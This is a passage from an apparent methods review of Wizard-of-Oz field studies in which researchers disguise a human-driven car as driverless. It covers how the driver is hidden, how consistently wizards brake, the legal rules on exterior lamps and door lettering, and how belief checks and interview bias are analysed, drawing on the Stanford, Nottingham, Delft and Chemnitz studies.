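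The second experiment took place in a public parking garage, where 24 recruited participants walked across the lane to a parking meter and back. A corner of the wall hid the approaching car from them, and a researcher on the phone to the driver timed each meeting. Every participant had 17 encounters, the first nine for training, and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. When the car was approaching, the median rating was 5 for the manual car, 3 for the automated car without lights and 5 for the automated car with them. When the car was standing still, the medians were 5, 4 and 5. When the car drove by before the pedestrian reached the lane, the ratings did not differ significantly.

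Everyone in both experiments believed the car was automated, but they saw a person at the wheel ignoring the road. The drop from 5 to 3 therefore shows how people feel about an inattentive person at the wheel of a car they believe drives itself, not how they would feel about an empty seat. The lights had their effect after the team had explained them, so a passer-by might gain less from them. The statistical test was designed for separate groups, although the same 24 people gave all the ratings.

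In the group's earlier study of 13 pedestrians, Habibovic and colleagues removed the fake driver for the last two of eight encounters. The real driver was still visible in the right-hand seat, so pedestrians saw a car with a passenger and no driver. To make the car look completely empty, a team has to hide the real driver as well.

### Mirror film over the real driver

Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, combined two disguises in a left-hand-drive Toyota Prius in Japan, where drivers sit on the right. They put a dummy wheel on the right and hid the real driver on the left behind mirror film. The right half of the windscreen had to stay see-through because participants needed to see either a dummy driver or an empty seat there.

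Mirror film hides a driver mainly by making the reflection brighter. In the example with the pale wall, a film that reflects half of the light and lets 20% through leaves the driver's face at a brightness of 4 but raises the reflection from 8 to 50. The wizard sees as much as through plain 20% film. The film hides the wizard only when the street is brighter than the cabin. After dark, with a lamp on inside the car, pedestrians can see the wizard, who sees reflections in the glass.

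The study took place on the second basement level of Toyota Stadium's car park, which the team closed to the public. The car averaged about 4 km/h and never exceeded 8 km/h, so the wizard's reduced view mattered less than it would on a street. Thirty-two people aged 23 to 68 imagined that they had parked and were walking to the lift. The team told them, falsely, that the automated car was driverless and had sensors to detect them.

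Each participant met the car 20 times, five in each of four conditions. First the dummy driver held the wheel and waved the pedestrian across once the car had stopped. Next the seat was empty. Then the empty car showed a message in Japanese meaning that it would not move. Finally the team explained how the message worked and repeated the runs. Participants strongly agreed that the car's intention was easy to understand in 59.4% of runs with the dummy driver, 22.5% with the empty seat, 54.4% with the message and 66.3% after the explanation. They agreed that they had hesitated in 14.4% of runs with the dummy driver and 42.5% with the empty seat.

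Liu and colleagues always ran the conditions in this order, to match the order in which they expected such cars to reach the market. Some of the later improvement may therefore be due to practice, because by the last condition people had watched the car stop for them 15 times. Practice cannot explain why ratings fell when the dummy driver was removed, but that step also removed the driver's friendly wave. A driver who sat there without waving might have helped little more than an empty seat.

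### Driving from the passenger seat

A team that cannot get a car with its wheel on the other side can give the controls to the passenger. Berge and colleagues cite Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018) as the example. On a closed road in the Netherlands, a fake driver sat behind the real wheel while the passenger drove with a joystick. People in front of the car see two occupants in a normal car, and the fake driver can take both hands off a wheel that visibly turns, which may not be possible with a dummy wheel.

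From the side, a joystick is easier to hide than a second steering wheel. The wizard looks out through clear glass but needs extra mirrors, because the car's own are positioned for someone in the driver's seat. Like the false wheel, this disguise cannot make the car look empty, but it suits questions about drivers who have stopped paying attention.

### The same car with a driver in view

To learn how a missing driver affects people's reactions, researchers have to compare the disguised car with the same car when its driver is visible. If they use a different car, people may be reacting to the sensors, the stickers or the model. Berge and colleagues used the same grey Toyota Yaris for both conditions on a fenced-off part of the Delft University of Technology campus, where 37 cyclists each passed it eight times. In half of the encounters, the driver wore a seat costume and held the bottom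 of the wheel. In the other half, the driver wore no costume, held the top of the wheel and looked straight at the cyclist. The team used orders such as hidden, visible, visible, hidden so that the driver did not have to put on or take off the costume before every run.

Tinted glass makes it awkward to compare a hidden driver with a visible one, because the film hides the driver in every run. Chen and colleagues and Lau and colleagues kept the driver hidden and compared light signals with no signals. Their studies can show the effect of adding a signal to a car with black glass, but not the effect of hiding the driver. To measure both, a team has to remove the film between runs or use two cars that are identical except for the film.

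Even clear glass may hide a driver who is meant to be seen. According to Berge and colleagues, a 2020 study by Hensch and colleagues found that only 52% of participants noticed a driver in plain view, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. In Berge and colleagues' own study, once cyclists were told to look, they judged correctly in 93% of trials whether anyone was at the wheel, but they passed close to a slow car, which may have made this easier.

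When people fail to notice a visible driver, the difference measured in a study shrinks. Suppose that seeing a driver raises the share of people who cross by 10 percentage points. If only 52% of people notice the visible driver, and nobody imagines a driver in the empty seat, the study will find a difference of 5.2 points. The team might then conclude that drivers hardly matter, when nearly half the people who encountered a visible driver never noticed one.

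Before each session, someone should photograph the windscreen with an undisguised driver in the seat, from where the pedestrians will stand and at the distances from which people decide whether to cross. If the driver does not show in the photographs, the team can reverse the direction of approach or wait for the sun to move. It should also mix visible-driver and hidden-driver runs within the same hour, because glare would differ between them if one kind were done in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

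## Driving and equipping the car so that it passes for automated

Once the driver is out of sight, people judge the car by how it moves and what is on the outside. The hidden driver, or wizard, also has to drive safely with a restricted view. Müller, Weinbeer and Bengler (2019), in *Using the wizard of Oz paradigm to prototype automated vehicles*, identified four demands on such studies. Participants must believe that the vehicle is really automated, and it must behave as an automated vehicle would. The wizard must be able to repeat the chosen driving style on different occasions, and other wizards must be able to reproduce it.

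### Training the wizard

The Stanford and Nottingham drivers first learned the route without a disguise, then practised in the seat costume in a quiet area, and finally drove the route in costume. At Stanford, Rothenbücher and colleagues ran the final stage only when no pedestrians were about, and the driver repeated each stage until he felt comfortable. At Nottingham, the researcher who would ride in the back joined the driver from the first laps so they could work out where to switch the external displays. They then fitted the displays and practised switching them with the car parked.

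This order adds one difficulty at a time. But feeling comfortable is a weak test of readiness, because a driver can be at ease and still overlook someone at the edge of the fabric panel. A team should add a practical test on an empty route. The wizard, in full costume and gloves, could make emergency stops when a colleague calls out, swerve round a cone, and point out people standing at different places near the car. Any replacement wizard should pass the same test.

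The Nottingham driver fastened the seat belt before putting on the costume, which keeps the belt against the body. The front of the costume still sits between the driver and the airbag, so a team should ask a vehicle safety engineer about it before anyone wears it in traffic.

### Timing the approach and watching the road

The Stanford team found it hard to get the car and the pedestrian to the crossing at the same moment. They rehearsed the coordinator's radio calls with a researcher playing the pedestrian. They also suggest a simpler method, in which the driver learns to drive from the waiting place to the crossing in a fixed time. A spotter signals the driver when a pedestrian passes a mark on the pavement that is the same time from the crossing on foot.

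If the car needs 12 seconds to reach the crossing and a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, the mark for starting the car's approach belongs 16.8 metres from the crossing. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second will arrive two seconds after the car, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second will arrive 1.5 seconds before it. If the driver changes speed to correct for this, each pedestrian sees a different approach. A team comparing driving styles should therefore keep the approach fixed, unless safety requires a change, and discard badly timed encounters by a rule set beforehand.

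Large and colleagues avoided the timing problem by driving laps and meeting whoever was at the crossings. A researcher in the back stayed in view, to look like a passenger in a driverless taxi, and talked to the driver throughout to make sure the driver had seen every pedestrian. The researcher also worked the displays with push buttons. Checking for pedestrians and working the displays are both most demanding just as the car nears a crossing. A switch on the brake pedal could trigger the "giving way" message once the researcher had armed it, leaving the researcher more attention for the road.

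### When to stop a run

Neither the Stanford nor the Nottingham publication gives conditions for stopping a run, though the first day at Nottingham showed that a team needs them. That day, a group of students stepped into the road, came up to the side of the car and noticed the driver's arms. From the second day, the spotters also had to keep people away if they became too inquisitive. Two other students followed the car to the car park where the team made its adjustments.

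A team should agree its own list before the first run. It should stop if:

- someone touches the car, stands beside it or stays in front of it;
- the wizard or the observer loses sight of a person near the car's path;
- the radio fails or nobody answers a message;
- a child without an adult approaches, or someone who seems confused or frightened;
- low sun, rain or dusk reduces the wizard's view;
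- the costume slips, or the wizard feels hot, tired or unwell.

Anyone on the team should be able to call off a run with one agreed word, and the wizard should obey without asking why. If the car is already among pedestrians, the wizard should stop and wait. Otherwise it may be safer to drive on to the waiting area as an ordinary motorist would. The wizard must be able to pull off the head cover with one hand, and nobody should try to keep up the deception while dealing with the problem.

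### The design of the Nottingham study

Large and colleagues drove a Nissan Leaf on a circular route around the university campus, which is open to the public and has a speed limit of 20 mph. The route included three zebra crossings and one unmarked place where people often cross, all near junctions. The team mounted a panel of coloured LEDs on the front of the bonnet and a strip of LEDs above the windscreen. They used these to create three displays, which differed in how human they looked, and compared them with having the lights off.

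| Display | Panel on the bonnet | Strip above the windscreen | Pedestrians analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Moving eyes, then a smile and "I am giving way" | Lit to show automated mode | 276 |
| Abstract eye | Blank | A moving "eye" that narrows and blinks when the car gives way | 74 |
| Car symbol | A picture of a car and "giving way" | A moving "eye" that shows which side the pedestrian is on | 71 |
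| None | Blank | Blank | 99 |

The researcher in the back switched each display through a fixed sequence. It showed automated mode between crossings and scanning as the car approached one. When the car began to brake for someone, the researcher switched it to giving way, with separate versions for pedestrians on the left, on the right and on both sides. Once they had crossed, the researcher switched back to scanning and the car drove off.

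The team collected data on three days in one week, in dry, bright weather, usually in the late morning or early afternoon. It ran all four conditions each day, with the same number of laps for each. Cameras inside the car recorded about ten hours of video, from which the researchers analysed the 130 minutes at the four crossings. A spotter in a high-visibility jacket at each crossing offered pedestrians a code for an online survey.

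The team showed each display for about the same time, 32.5 minutes of analysed video, but could not balance the number of people who saw it. More than half of the 520 pedestrians encountered the face, which suggests that the crossings were busier during those laps. People in a crowd follow one another across, so crowding could account for part of any difference in behaviour between the displays. The displays also differed in size and position, as well as in their human features. The face and the car symbol used the large panel on the bonnet, while the abstract eye used only the strip, so the study cannot separate the effects of size and position from those of the design.

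The driver braked gently, drove cautiously and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross, but Large and colleagues did not record the car's motion. They noted from the video when the car was slowing, standing or moving off, but not how fast it approached or how hard it braked. They acknowledge that braking probably varied, for instance when a pedestrian arrived late. Because the "giving way" message came on when braking began, any change in the braking point also changed how long people had to read it.

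### How much a driver's braking varies

A small difference in how hard the hidden driver brakes changes when a pedestrian sees the car start to slow. The distance a car needs to stop under steady braking is its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), a car needs 17.4 metres to stop at 2 m/s² and 11.6 metres at 3 m/s². To stop at the same line, the hidden driver therefore has to start the harder braking 5.8 metres closer to it. Both stops would feel fairly ordinary to the driver, but a pedestrian waiting for the car to slow down sees it do so about 0.7 seconds later with the harder braking.

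Karjanto, Md. Yusof and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating autonomous driving styles*, measured how closely people can follow a set driving style. Two drivers took an Audi A3 along a private campus road in Eindhoven. A screen showed them their current acceleration, with purple for a style as smooth as a tram's, green for defensive and red for assertive. Each driver made five stops from 30 km/h in each style. The table converts the results to m/s² and gives each driver's mean and standard deviation. The last two columns assume that the driver brakes steadily and always stops at the same line. They show the distance between the braking points for a stop one standard deviation softer than the driver's average and a stop one standard deviation harder.

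| Style | Target | Driver A | Driver B | Shift for A | Shift for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram-like | 1.4 | 1.3 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 0.2 | 4.2 m (0.5 s) | 5.0 m (0.6 s) |
| Defensive | 2.6 | 3.0 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.5 | 3.0 m (0.4 s) | 3.3 m (0.4 s) |
| Assertive | 5.4 | 4.6 ± 0.7 | 4.8 ± 0.6 | 2.3 m (0.3 s) | 1.8 m (0.2 s) |

Braking force varied least in the gentlest stops, but the point where braking starts would vary most, because a slight change in gentle braking moves that point by several metres. Hidden-driver studies tend to use gentle braking for safety, so a team cannot assume that a cautious driving style is also consistent.

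Across all the manoeuvres in the study, which also included pulling away, cornering and crossing a speed hump, the drivers stayed within the intended range in 92 of 110 trials. Braking was harder than pulling away. Half of the defensive stops fell outside the range, and driver B never braked within the tram-like range. The car had a manual gearbox, so the drivers had to work the clutch as well as the brake, unlike in an electric or automatic car. But neither driver wore a costume or had to deal with pedestrians. With two drivers making five stops each, the results give only a rough idea of how other wizards would perform.

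In their 2019 study of a hidden driver, Fuest and colleagues found that more complex speed patterns were harder for the driver to follow, and that stopping at an exact point was especially hard. If the car stops two metres short on some runs, pedestrians may feel safer because they have more room, regardless of the display or the empty seat.

### Instructions and driving aids

Bengler, Omozik and Müller describe several ways to instruct a wizard. Some teams give a comparison, such as driving like a professional limousine driver. Others describe the style in words, including how to pull away, where to sit in the lane and how much distance to keep. The most exact instructions give figures, such as a top speed or a permitted range of acceleration. Bengler and his co-authors think wizards will find it hard to monitor figures while driving, so they favour using comparisons to instruct the wizard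 and figures to check the driving afterwards.

Some driving targets are easier for the wizard to follow if the team converts them into speeds. In a bend, sideways acceleration is the speed squared divided by the radius. On the corner that Karjanto and colleagues used, with a radius of 15.6 metres, their defensive target of 2.8 m/s² worked out at 24 km/h. On a straight approach, a cone or a chalk mark can show the wizard where to brake.

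A decision-ladder analysis breaks a task into what a person must perceive, decide and do. Applied to the wizard's task, it suggests that a display could help by showing forward and sideways acceleration, the distance to the vehicle in front, and lane position. *Development and Initial Evaluation of an Assisting Display Concept for Driving Wizards* (Scheiter, Fahmüller and colleagues, 2021) presents three prototype displays and assesses them by heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators check a design against usability principles. Such a check can reveal a confusing layout, but only driving trials can show whether wizards brake more consistently with the display than without. Near a crossing, a wizard should be watching pedestrians, not a screen, so these displays suit training and long approaches better than the last 20 metres before a crossing.

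Cruise control can keep the approach speed constant until the wizard brakes. Adaptive cruise control also adjusts the distance to the car in front, and a lane-keeping system can help with the steering. But Bengler and his co-authors warn that a team using these aids may end up imitating today's assistance systems instead of a future automated vehicle. In an electric car, the wizard can also slow down by lifting off the accelerator, and the motor will brake the car. This may be easier to repeat consistently than pressing a brake pedal, but the team would have to measure it in its own car, and the wizard's foot should still cover the brake.

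None of these aids shows how an automated vehicle should drive. Bengler and his co-authors propose an "inverted" Turing test, which would check whether a human driver can pass for the machine. They also want researchers to compare the wizard's driving with that of a real automated vehicle. Without such a comparison, a team can show that its wizard drove consistently, but not that the driving was realistic.

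### What to record and report

For every encounter, a team should log:

- the car's speed and position, at least ten times a second;
- when the wizard touched the brake, and where the car stopped;
- what the display showed, with the time of each change;
- where the pedestrian was when braking began;
- who was driving, and the weather, light and traffic.

All the clocks, including those in the cameras, need to agree. An ordinary satellite receiver can be off by several metres, which is as large as the shifts in the table above, so the team needs a corrected satellite signal or marks on the road that show up in the video. Accelerometer readings can also be wrong. For the assertive stops, Karjanto and colleagues' accelerometer gave an average of 4.7 m/s², while the figure calculated from the speed readings of the car's own electronics was 3.5 m/s². They attributed such differences partly to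 the cobbled road.

For each wizard and each day, the report should give the number of runs in each condition and the mean, standard deviation and range of the approach speed, the distance at which braking began, the deceleration and the stopping position. It should also say how many runs the team discarded and by what rule. A graph with one speed curve per run shows more than these averages, because a reader can see whether the wizard hesitated or crept forward.

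Differences in driving between conditions are a more serious problem than random variation within them. If braking varies at random, the study needs more runs to detect an effect. But if the wizard brakes half a second earlier whenever the display is on, the display will seem to work even if nobody reads it. The wizard should therefore not know which display is showing, wherever the team can arrange this safely. Without motion data from Nottingham, a reader cannot rule out that the car approached differently under different displays.

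### Sensors and lettering

Teams add false sensors and lettering because people often don't look at the driver's seat. This worked at Stanford, where most people noticed the car before it reached the crossing. The Nottingham car carried only the branding of a research project and its partners, and nothing was added to claim it was driverless. Of 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 had not realised before crossing that the car had a lit display on its bonnet, which people can miss when they are watching the car's speed.

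However, the more clearly the props mark the car as automated, the less a team learns about how pedestrians react to the empty seat itself. A pedestrian who reads "autonomous car" on the door already expects an automated car before looking for a driver. Visible sensors may also suggest that the car can detect people reliably, and some people will want to test that. Large and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which pedestrians played with the car to try out its sensors or behaved aggressively towards it. Lettering and visible sensors can therefore also make the hidden driver's job more dangerous.

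A team can measure the effect of the props by running the car with and without them, hiding the driver on some runs of each kind. If people behave the same way around a car with props whether or not they can see its driver, their reaction comes from the props. The props should resemble those on the vehicles the study is meant to represent. A home-made scanner may convince people in a town without automated cars but look wrong to those who pass driverless taxis every day.

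### Exterior lamps and the words on the door

Road law restricts the lights a team can add. In Britain, the Road Vehicles Lighting Regulations 1989 generally prohibit red lights to the front and lamps that flash automatically, with exceptions such as direction indicators. They also prohibit ordinary cars from carrying anything that resembles a blue emergency beacon. The red strip on the Alcalá car's front bumper would be a problem on a British road, and a blinking "eye" might count as a flashing lamp. Large and colleagues chose blue-green, following a recommendation in an international standard that was then under review. The colour avoids confusion with brake lights and indicators, but a team should check that it doesn't look blue from a distance.

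German law allows only the lamps that its vehicle regulations require or permit, so an added display needs an exemption on public roads. California's Vehicle Code generally requires lights visible from the front to be white or yellow, and bans flashing lights unless it specifically allows them. The team should agree on the colour, brightness and movement of its lights with the vehicle authority before building the display.

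The Nottingham displays showed what the car was doing and left the decision to cross to the pedestrian, because under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should not wave, flash their lights or use the horn to invite pedestrians across. An instruction such as "Cross now" would be dangerous on a road where another vehicle might overtake the stopped car.

Calling a human-driven car self-driving also raises a legal question under Part 4 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which deals with marketing. Section 78 allows the government to reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and section 79 concerns communications likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself. Both are aimed at businesses that promote or supply products and services, so a sticker on a university's research car is unlikely to be an offence. The risk is greater if a manufacturer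 lends the car, puts its logo on the door and uses the footage in publicity. A team should check which parts of the Act are in force and which terms the government has reserved.

Wording such as "automated driving research" reduces the problem because it describes the project accurately without specifying who is driving. The wizard is still the legal driver, regardless of the lettering on the door, and is responsible for speeding, careless driving and insurance. The team should tell the insurer exactly what it plans to do, and warn the police and campus security, who may otherwise get calls about a car that appears to have no driver.

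## Checking whether people noticed the empty seat and believed it

In a belief check, researchers ask people whether they noticed that no driver was visible and whether they thought the car drove itself. Researchers often reduce the answers to one figure. In their 2015 report on the Stanford car, Rothenbücher and colleagues wrote that they had convinced more than 80% of participants that it was driving "autonomously without a driver". That figure combines whether people noticed the empty seat with whether they believed the car drove itself.

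### Looking, seeing and believing

| Situation | What the person might tell an interviewer |
|---|---|
| Did not look at the car | "I was on my phone." |
| Looked, but could not make out who was inside | "I didn't see a driver, but the windscreen was all reflections." |
| Saw that the driver's seat was empty | "There was nobody behind the wheel." |
| Believed that the car drove itself | "It must be one of those self-driving cars." |

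If an interviewer asks only whether people saw a driver, everyone in the first three rows will say no, but only those in the third row know that the seat looked empty.

People can also believe that the car drives itself without noticing that the driver's seat is empty. Of the 30 people Rothenbücher and colleagues interviewed at Stanford, 24 had noticed that there was no driver, four were not sure and two had not noticed. Yet 26 thought the car was driving itself, so at least two of them thought so without being certain that the seat was empty. The lettering on the door may have persuaded them. Two other interviewees thought the car might be remote-controlled. Both had probably seen the empty seat, in which case at least four of the 26 had not clearly seen it.

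Noticing the empty seat and believing that the car drives itself tend to go together. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports a field study with 130 people in the Netherlands and an online study in which 101 people watched videos of hidden-driver cars. Fewer people believed that the car was driving itself in the online study than in the field, and noticing the missing driver was the only significant predictor of belief. Li and colleagues conclude that the illusion depends on hiding the driver. But belief may also partly affect what people report noticing, because someone who has decided that a car drives itself may be more willing to say that the seat was empty.

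### What to ask, and in what order

The Stanford interviewers first asked people to describe their experience with the car and what they had observed about it, and to say whether anything about it was special. They asked only afterwards how people thought the car was moving and whether it was moving on its own. Their last question about belief was "Could you tell that there was no driver in the car?"

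The order of the questions matters because a person asked specifically about the driver learns from the question that there was none, and may agree out of politeness or embarrassment. An interviewer who asks this first can no longer find out what the person would have mentioned unprompted.

The introduction to an interview can give away just as much. At Stanford, the interviewers explained the purpose of the study and obtained consent before asking any questions. The paper does not give their wording, but any mention of automated cars would have made the later answers less reliable. The interviewers in *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI* (Hensch, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) used a better order. They obtained consent, asked what people had seen and believed, and explained the study only before the second half of the interview.

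A team could use this sequence:

1. What happened when you crossed just now?
2. What did you notice about the car?
3. Could you see into the front of the car? What did you see there?
4. Was anyone in the car, and where were they sitting?
5. Who or what do you think was driving?
6. How sure are you?
7. When did you first think that: before you crossed, while you were crossing, afterwards, or when I asked?
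8. Had you seen or heard about this car before?

The team should record whether people mention the empty seat in answer to the first two questions or only later. The third question distinguishes people who could not see into the car from those who saw an empty seat. The questions about the seat come before the question about who was driving because people who have just called the car self-driving may infer that the seat was empty. The Stanford interviewers used the opposite order. Asking about the seat first may also hint that something was odd about it, so a large study could use each order with half the interviewees and compare the answers.

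### Counting the people who were not sure

At Nottingham, Large and colleagues asked the 64 people who answered their survey whether they believed that the car was driving itself. Thirty-three said yes, 20 were not sure and 11 said no. The researchers combined the first two groups and reported that over 80% did not believe that someone was driving the car manually. By the same reasoning, 31 of the 64 (48%) did not believe that it was driving itself, because they were either unsure or said no.

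Small samples add further uncertainty. The usual way to express it is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that, over many random samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true share. The simplest formula works badly for small samples and shares near 100%. For 28 people out of 30, it gives a range of 84% to 102%. The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better one in 1927. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

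(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

At Stanford, 26 of the 30 people were believers, so *p* is 0.867 and *z*²/*n* is 0.128. The formula gives 0.825 ± 0.122, or 70% to 95%. The table shows the same calculation for the answers from both universities, with "not sure" treated in three ways.

| Answer | Yes / not sure / no | "Not sure" counted as no | "Not sure" left out | "Not sure" counted as yes |
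|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: noticed no driver | 24 / 4 / 2 | 80% (63–90%) | 92% (76–98%) | 93% (79–98%) |
| Stanford: thought it self-driving | 26 / 2 / 2 | 87% (70–95%) | 93% (77–98%) | 93% (79–98%) |
| Nottingham: thought it self-driving | 33 / 20 / 11 | 52% (40–63%) | 75% (61–85%) | 83% (72–90%) |

At Stanford, most interviewees believed the car had no driver, however the answers are counted. At Nottingham, about half did if only a clear yes counts, and a large majority did if the 20 "not sure" answers also count as yes. On the first count, the two studies' intervals for belief do not overlap, and the Stanford car was more convincing, but on the second they overlap widely.

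A team should publish the number of yes, no and unsure answers, but count only the clear yes answers in its headline figure. It should analyse the unsure group separately, because people who are unsure whether a car drives itself may still behave differently around it.

These intervals assume that each person answers independently. Large and colleagues think most of the people who saw through their disguise belonged to the group of students who noticed the driver's arms. If several of those students answered the survey, one discovery was counted several times, and the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows. Interviewing only one person from each group avoids this problem.

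Published belief rates are also hard to compare because studies count differently. Berge and colleagues list rates of 97% to 100% in three earlier studies, 60% to 88% in seven others, and 40% in the Dutch study where a passenger drove with a joystick.

### When people miss a driver in plain view

Answers to even a well-worded question are hard to interpret unless the team also asks people who met the car with its driver visible. Hensch and colleagues did this over three days in June 2018, in a car park between the canteen and the rest of the campus at Chemnitz University of Technology. The driver of a Ford Tourneo Connect was visible on some drives and wore a seat costume on others, when a matching cover was fitted to the passenger seat. A bar of lights on the roof showed one of three signals or stayed dark. The interviewers questioned 173 passers-by, each about one version of the car.

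| Answer | Driver hidden | Driver visible |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report seeing a driver | 79% | 48% |
| Thought the car drove itself | 59% | At most 31% |

The paper does not give the number of people in each column. If the groups were the same size, each figure would be uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way.

In the visible-driver group, 48% of people failed to report the driver (a miss). Glare may not be the only reason, since some people may not have looked. When the seat was meant to look empty, up to 21% of people reported a driver (a false alarm). Some may have assumed there was a driver because cars normally have one, while others may have seen through the costume or glimpsed the second researcher in the car.

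Of the people who met the disguised car, 79% reported seeing no driver, but so did nearly half of those who met the visible driver. Only the difference, 31 percentage points, can be due to what was in the seat. For belief, the difference is at least 28 points.

The people who thought the car drove itself even though its driver was in view may have got the idea from the lights on the roof. But of the 137 people who described what they thought the lights meant, only 10 connected them with an automated or driverless vehicle, and 22 connected them with the police.

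Hensch and colleagues attribute the gap between their 59% and Stanford's 87% to location, since people in Silicon Valley are more likely to expect an automated car. The "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers could explain it equally well.

People who fail to notice the empty seat can by themselves roughly halve its measured effect, and people who think an occupied seat is empty reduce it further. If only 31 people in 100 respond to what is in the seat, a true difference of 10 percentage points will be measured as about three points. The team would then need roughly ten times as many people to detect the difference as reliably as if everyone did.

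### Cyclists who looked but did not mention the empty seat

The Delft study by Berge and colleagues measured looking and noticing separately. The 37 cyclists wore eye-tracking glasses as they passed the car on the closed campus path. The team told them nothing about automation before the first four laps, two of which had a hidden driver. Afterwards, the interviewers asked the cyclists how they had dealt with the car, what they had looked at and whether anything had stood out.

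Eleven of the 37 cyclists (30%, Wilson interval 17% to 46%) mentioned that the car sometimes had no driver. Another 19 talked about a driver or a person in the car without saying that anyone was missing, and seven never mentioned a driver. Failure to look at the car explains little of this, because on average the cyclists looked at it at least once during the last ten seconds of 88% of their encounters.

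The team then told the cyclists that the car was sometimes driverless, and had them ride four more laps. This time they had to call out "Yes, driver" or "No driver" as soon as they could tell. They also had to read two letters from a sign on the other side of the path, which kept them from simply staring at the car. A software fault lost the recordings of three people, leaving 136 encounters by 34 cyclists.

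| What the cyclist called out | Driver visible | Driver hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, driver" | 63 | 4 |
| "No driver" | 5 | 64 |

The cyclists correctly reported whether a driver was visible in 127 of 136 encounters, or 93%. They missed 7% of the visible drivers and reported a driver in 6% of the encounters with a hidden one. Each cyclist gave four answers, so the 136 answers are not independent. Six of the 34 cyclists made all nine mistakes.

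After being told what to look for, the cyclists spent 44% of the last ten seconds looking at the car, up from 27% on the earlier laps. They focused on the area around the driver's position as they came close, and they slowed down slightly more. Some of these changes may have come from practice rather than the instructions, since the instructed laps always came last.

The 30% is a minimum, because some cyclists may have noticed the empty seat without thinking it worth mentioning. But they knew they were in an experiment and had two chances to notice it, while a passer-by usually has one and is thinking about something else. Researchers should therefore expect many bystanders to miss the empty seat unless something draws their attention to the car.

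*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 paper, reports that in everyday traffic some pedestrians were surprised by a hidden-driver car, while others did not notice that it was supposed to be automated. Berge and colleagues quote the paper's judgement that, without the props, few people would probably have noticed the missing driver. People who walk calmly past such a car may be comfortable with driverless vehicles, or they may not have noticed that the car appeared to be one.

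An empty seat that people notice only after crossing cannot have influenced their decision to cross, so the question sequence above asks when the thought occurred to them. One Delft cyclist, for example, noticed that the car seemed empty only while passing it, and turned round to look.

### Who stops to answer

People who answer a belief check are probably more interested in the car than those who walk on. Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews may have over-represented people who had enjoyed the encounter or were curious about the technology. At Nottingham, the spotters deliberately approached people who had reacted noticeably to the car. Those people then chose whether to fill in the survey, and could do so later, after talking to friends about what they had seen.

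People who gave no answer could greatly change the share of believers. The Stanford cameras filmed 49 people at the car park, where the interviews took place. If the 30 interviewees were among them, 19 people gave no answer. The share of believers among all 49 could be anywhere from 53%, if none of the 19 believed the car was driverless, to 92%, if all of them did. At Nottingham, the 64 respondents were 12% of the 520 people on video, and the same calculation gives a range of 6% to 94%. The extremes are unlikely, but the Wilson interval does not account for the missing answers, because it assumes a random sample.

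Both teams also cited footage of people photographing the car as evidence that the disguise worked. Such footage shows that some people were excited, but not how many others paid no attention. Some of the photographers may have been interested mainly in the sensors or the lights.

Interviewers can reduce the bias by choosing people with a fixed rule, such as every third person to pass a lamp post, whether or not they looked at the car. They should count refusals and ask people in a hurry one question they can answer while walking, such as "Did you notice anything about that car?" If those people mention the empty seat much less often than the ones who stop, the full interviews overstate how many people noticed it.

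### What to do with disbelievers

People who saw through the disguise did not experience what the team wanted to test, but dropping them could bias the results because they are not a random selection. The Nottingham students who got close enough to see through it were unusually curious, and curious people may also cross differently.

Suppose 100 people meet a car with a visible driver and 100 meet the same car with a hidden one. Half of each group are careful, and 60% of them cross in front of the car. The other half are in a hurry, and 90% of them cross. The empty seat has no effect on anyone. But careful people look more closely, and 30 of the 50 who meet the disguised car spot the hidden driver.

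| People who cross | Driver visible | Driver hidden, everyone | Driver hidden, disbelievers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| In a hurry | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| All | 75% | 75% | 81% |

Leaving out people who did not believe the seat was empty makes an empty seat seem to encourage crossing. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it comes from removing careful people from only one group.

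Excluding people for how they looked at the car carries a similar risk. Hensch and colleagues could see the head movements of 1,018 pedestrians on video, but left out everyone who never looked at the car or never looked away, which reduced the sample to 389. This suited their question about how long people looked, but the exclusion would hide part of a flashing light's effect if the light made people look who would otherwise have ignored the car.

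The main analysis should therefore include everyone and compare people by the car they met, whatever they believed about it. Hensch and colleagues compared feelings of safety this way. People felt safer when the driver was visible (*p* = 0.046), even though nearly half of that group had not reported seeing a driver. A second analysis can include only people who noticed the empty seat and believed the car was driving itself, if the team sets the rule for whom to include before seeing the data and publishes both results.

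For a second analysis of this kind, the team must know which answers belong to which person on the video. Large and colleagues could not match them, for practical and privacy reasons, so their belief figures describe the respondents as a group and cannot be used to explain how any one pedestrian behaved. A team that wants to match them, for instance by noting the time and place of each interview, has to include this in its ethics application.

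Excluding people who had heard about the hidden driver before they met the car is safer, because the version of the car they met cannot have affected what they already knew, and the team can apply the same rule to both groups.

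## Judging whether the reactions would carry over to real automated vehicles

People can fully believe that a staged car is automated and still behave differently around it than they would around an automated car they see every morning. How much this matters depends on the study's claim. For example, a study may correctly find that people understand one display better than another but misestimate how many people would trust either one.

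### What people did around the cars

In most of these studies, nearly everyone crossed in front of the car. In the Stanford car park, two of 67 people walked around it instead. Both did so on the second day, when the car drove jerkily, and both looked for a driver. The erratic driving may have deterred them more than the empty seat did, but two people are weak evidence. If the two days were equally busy, both cases would fall on the second day by chance one time in four.

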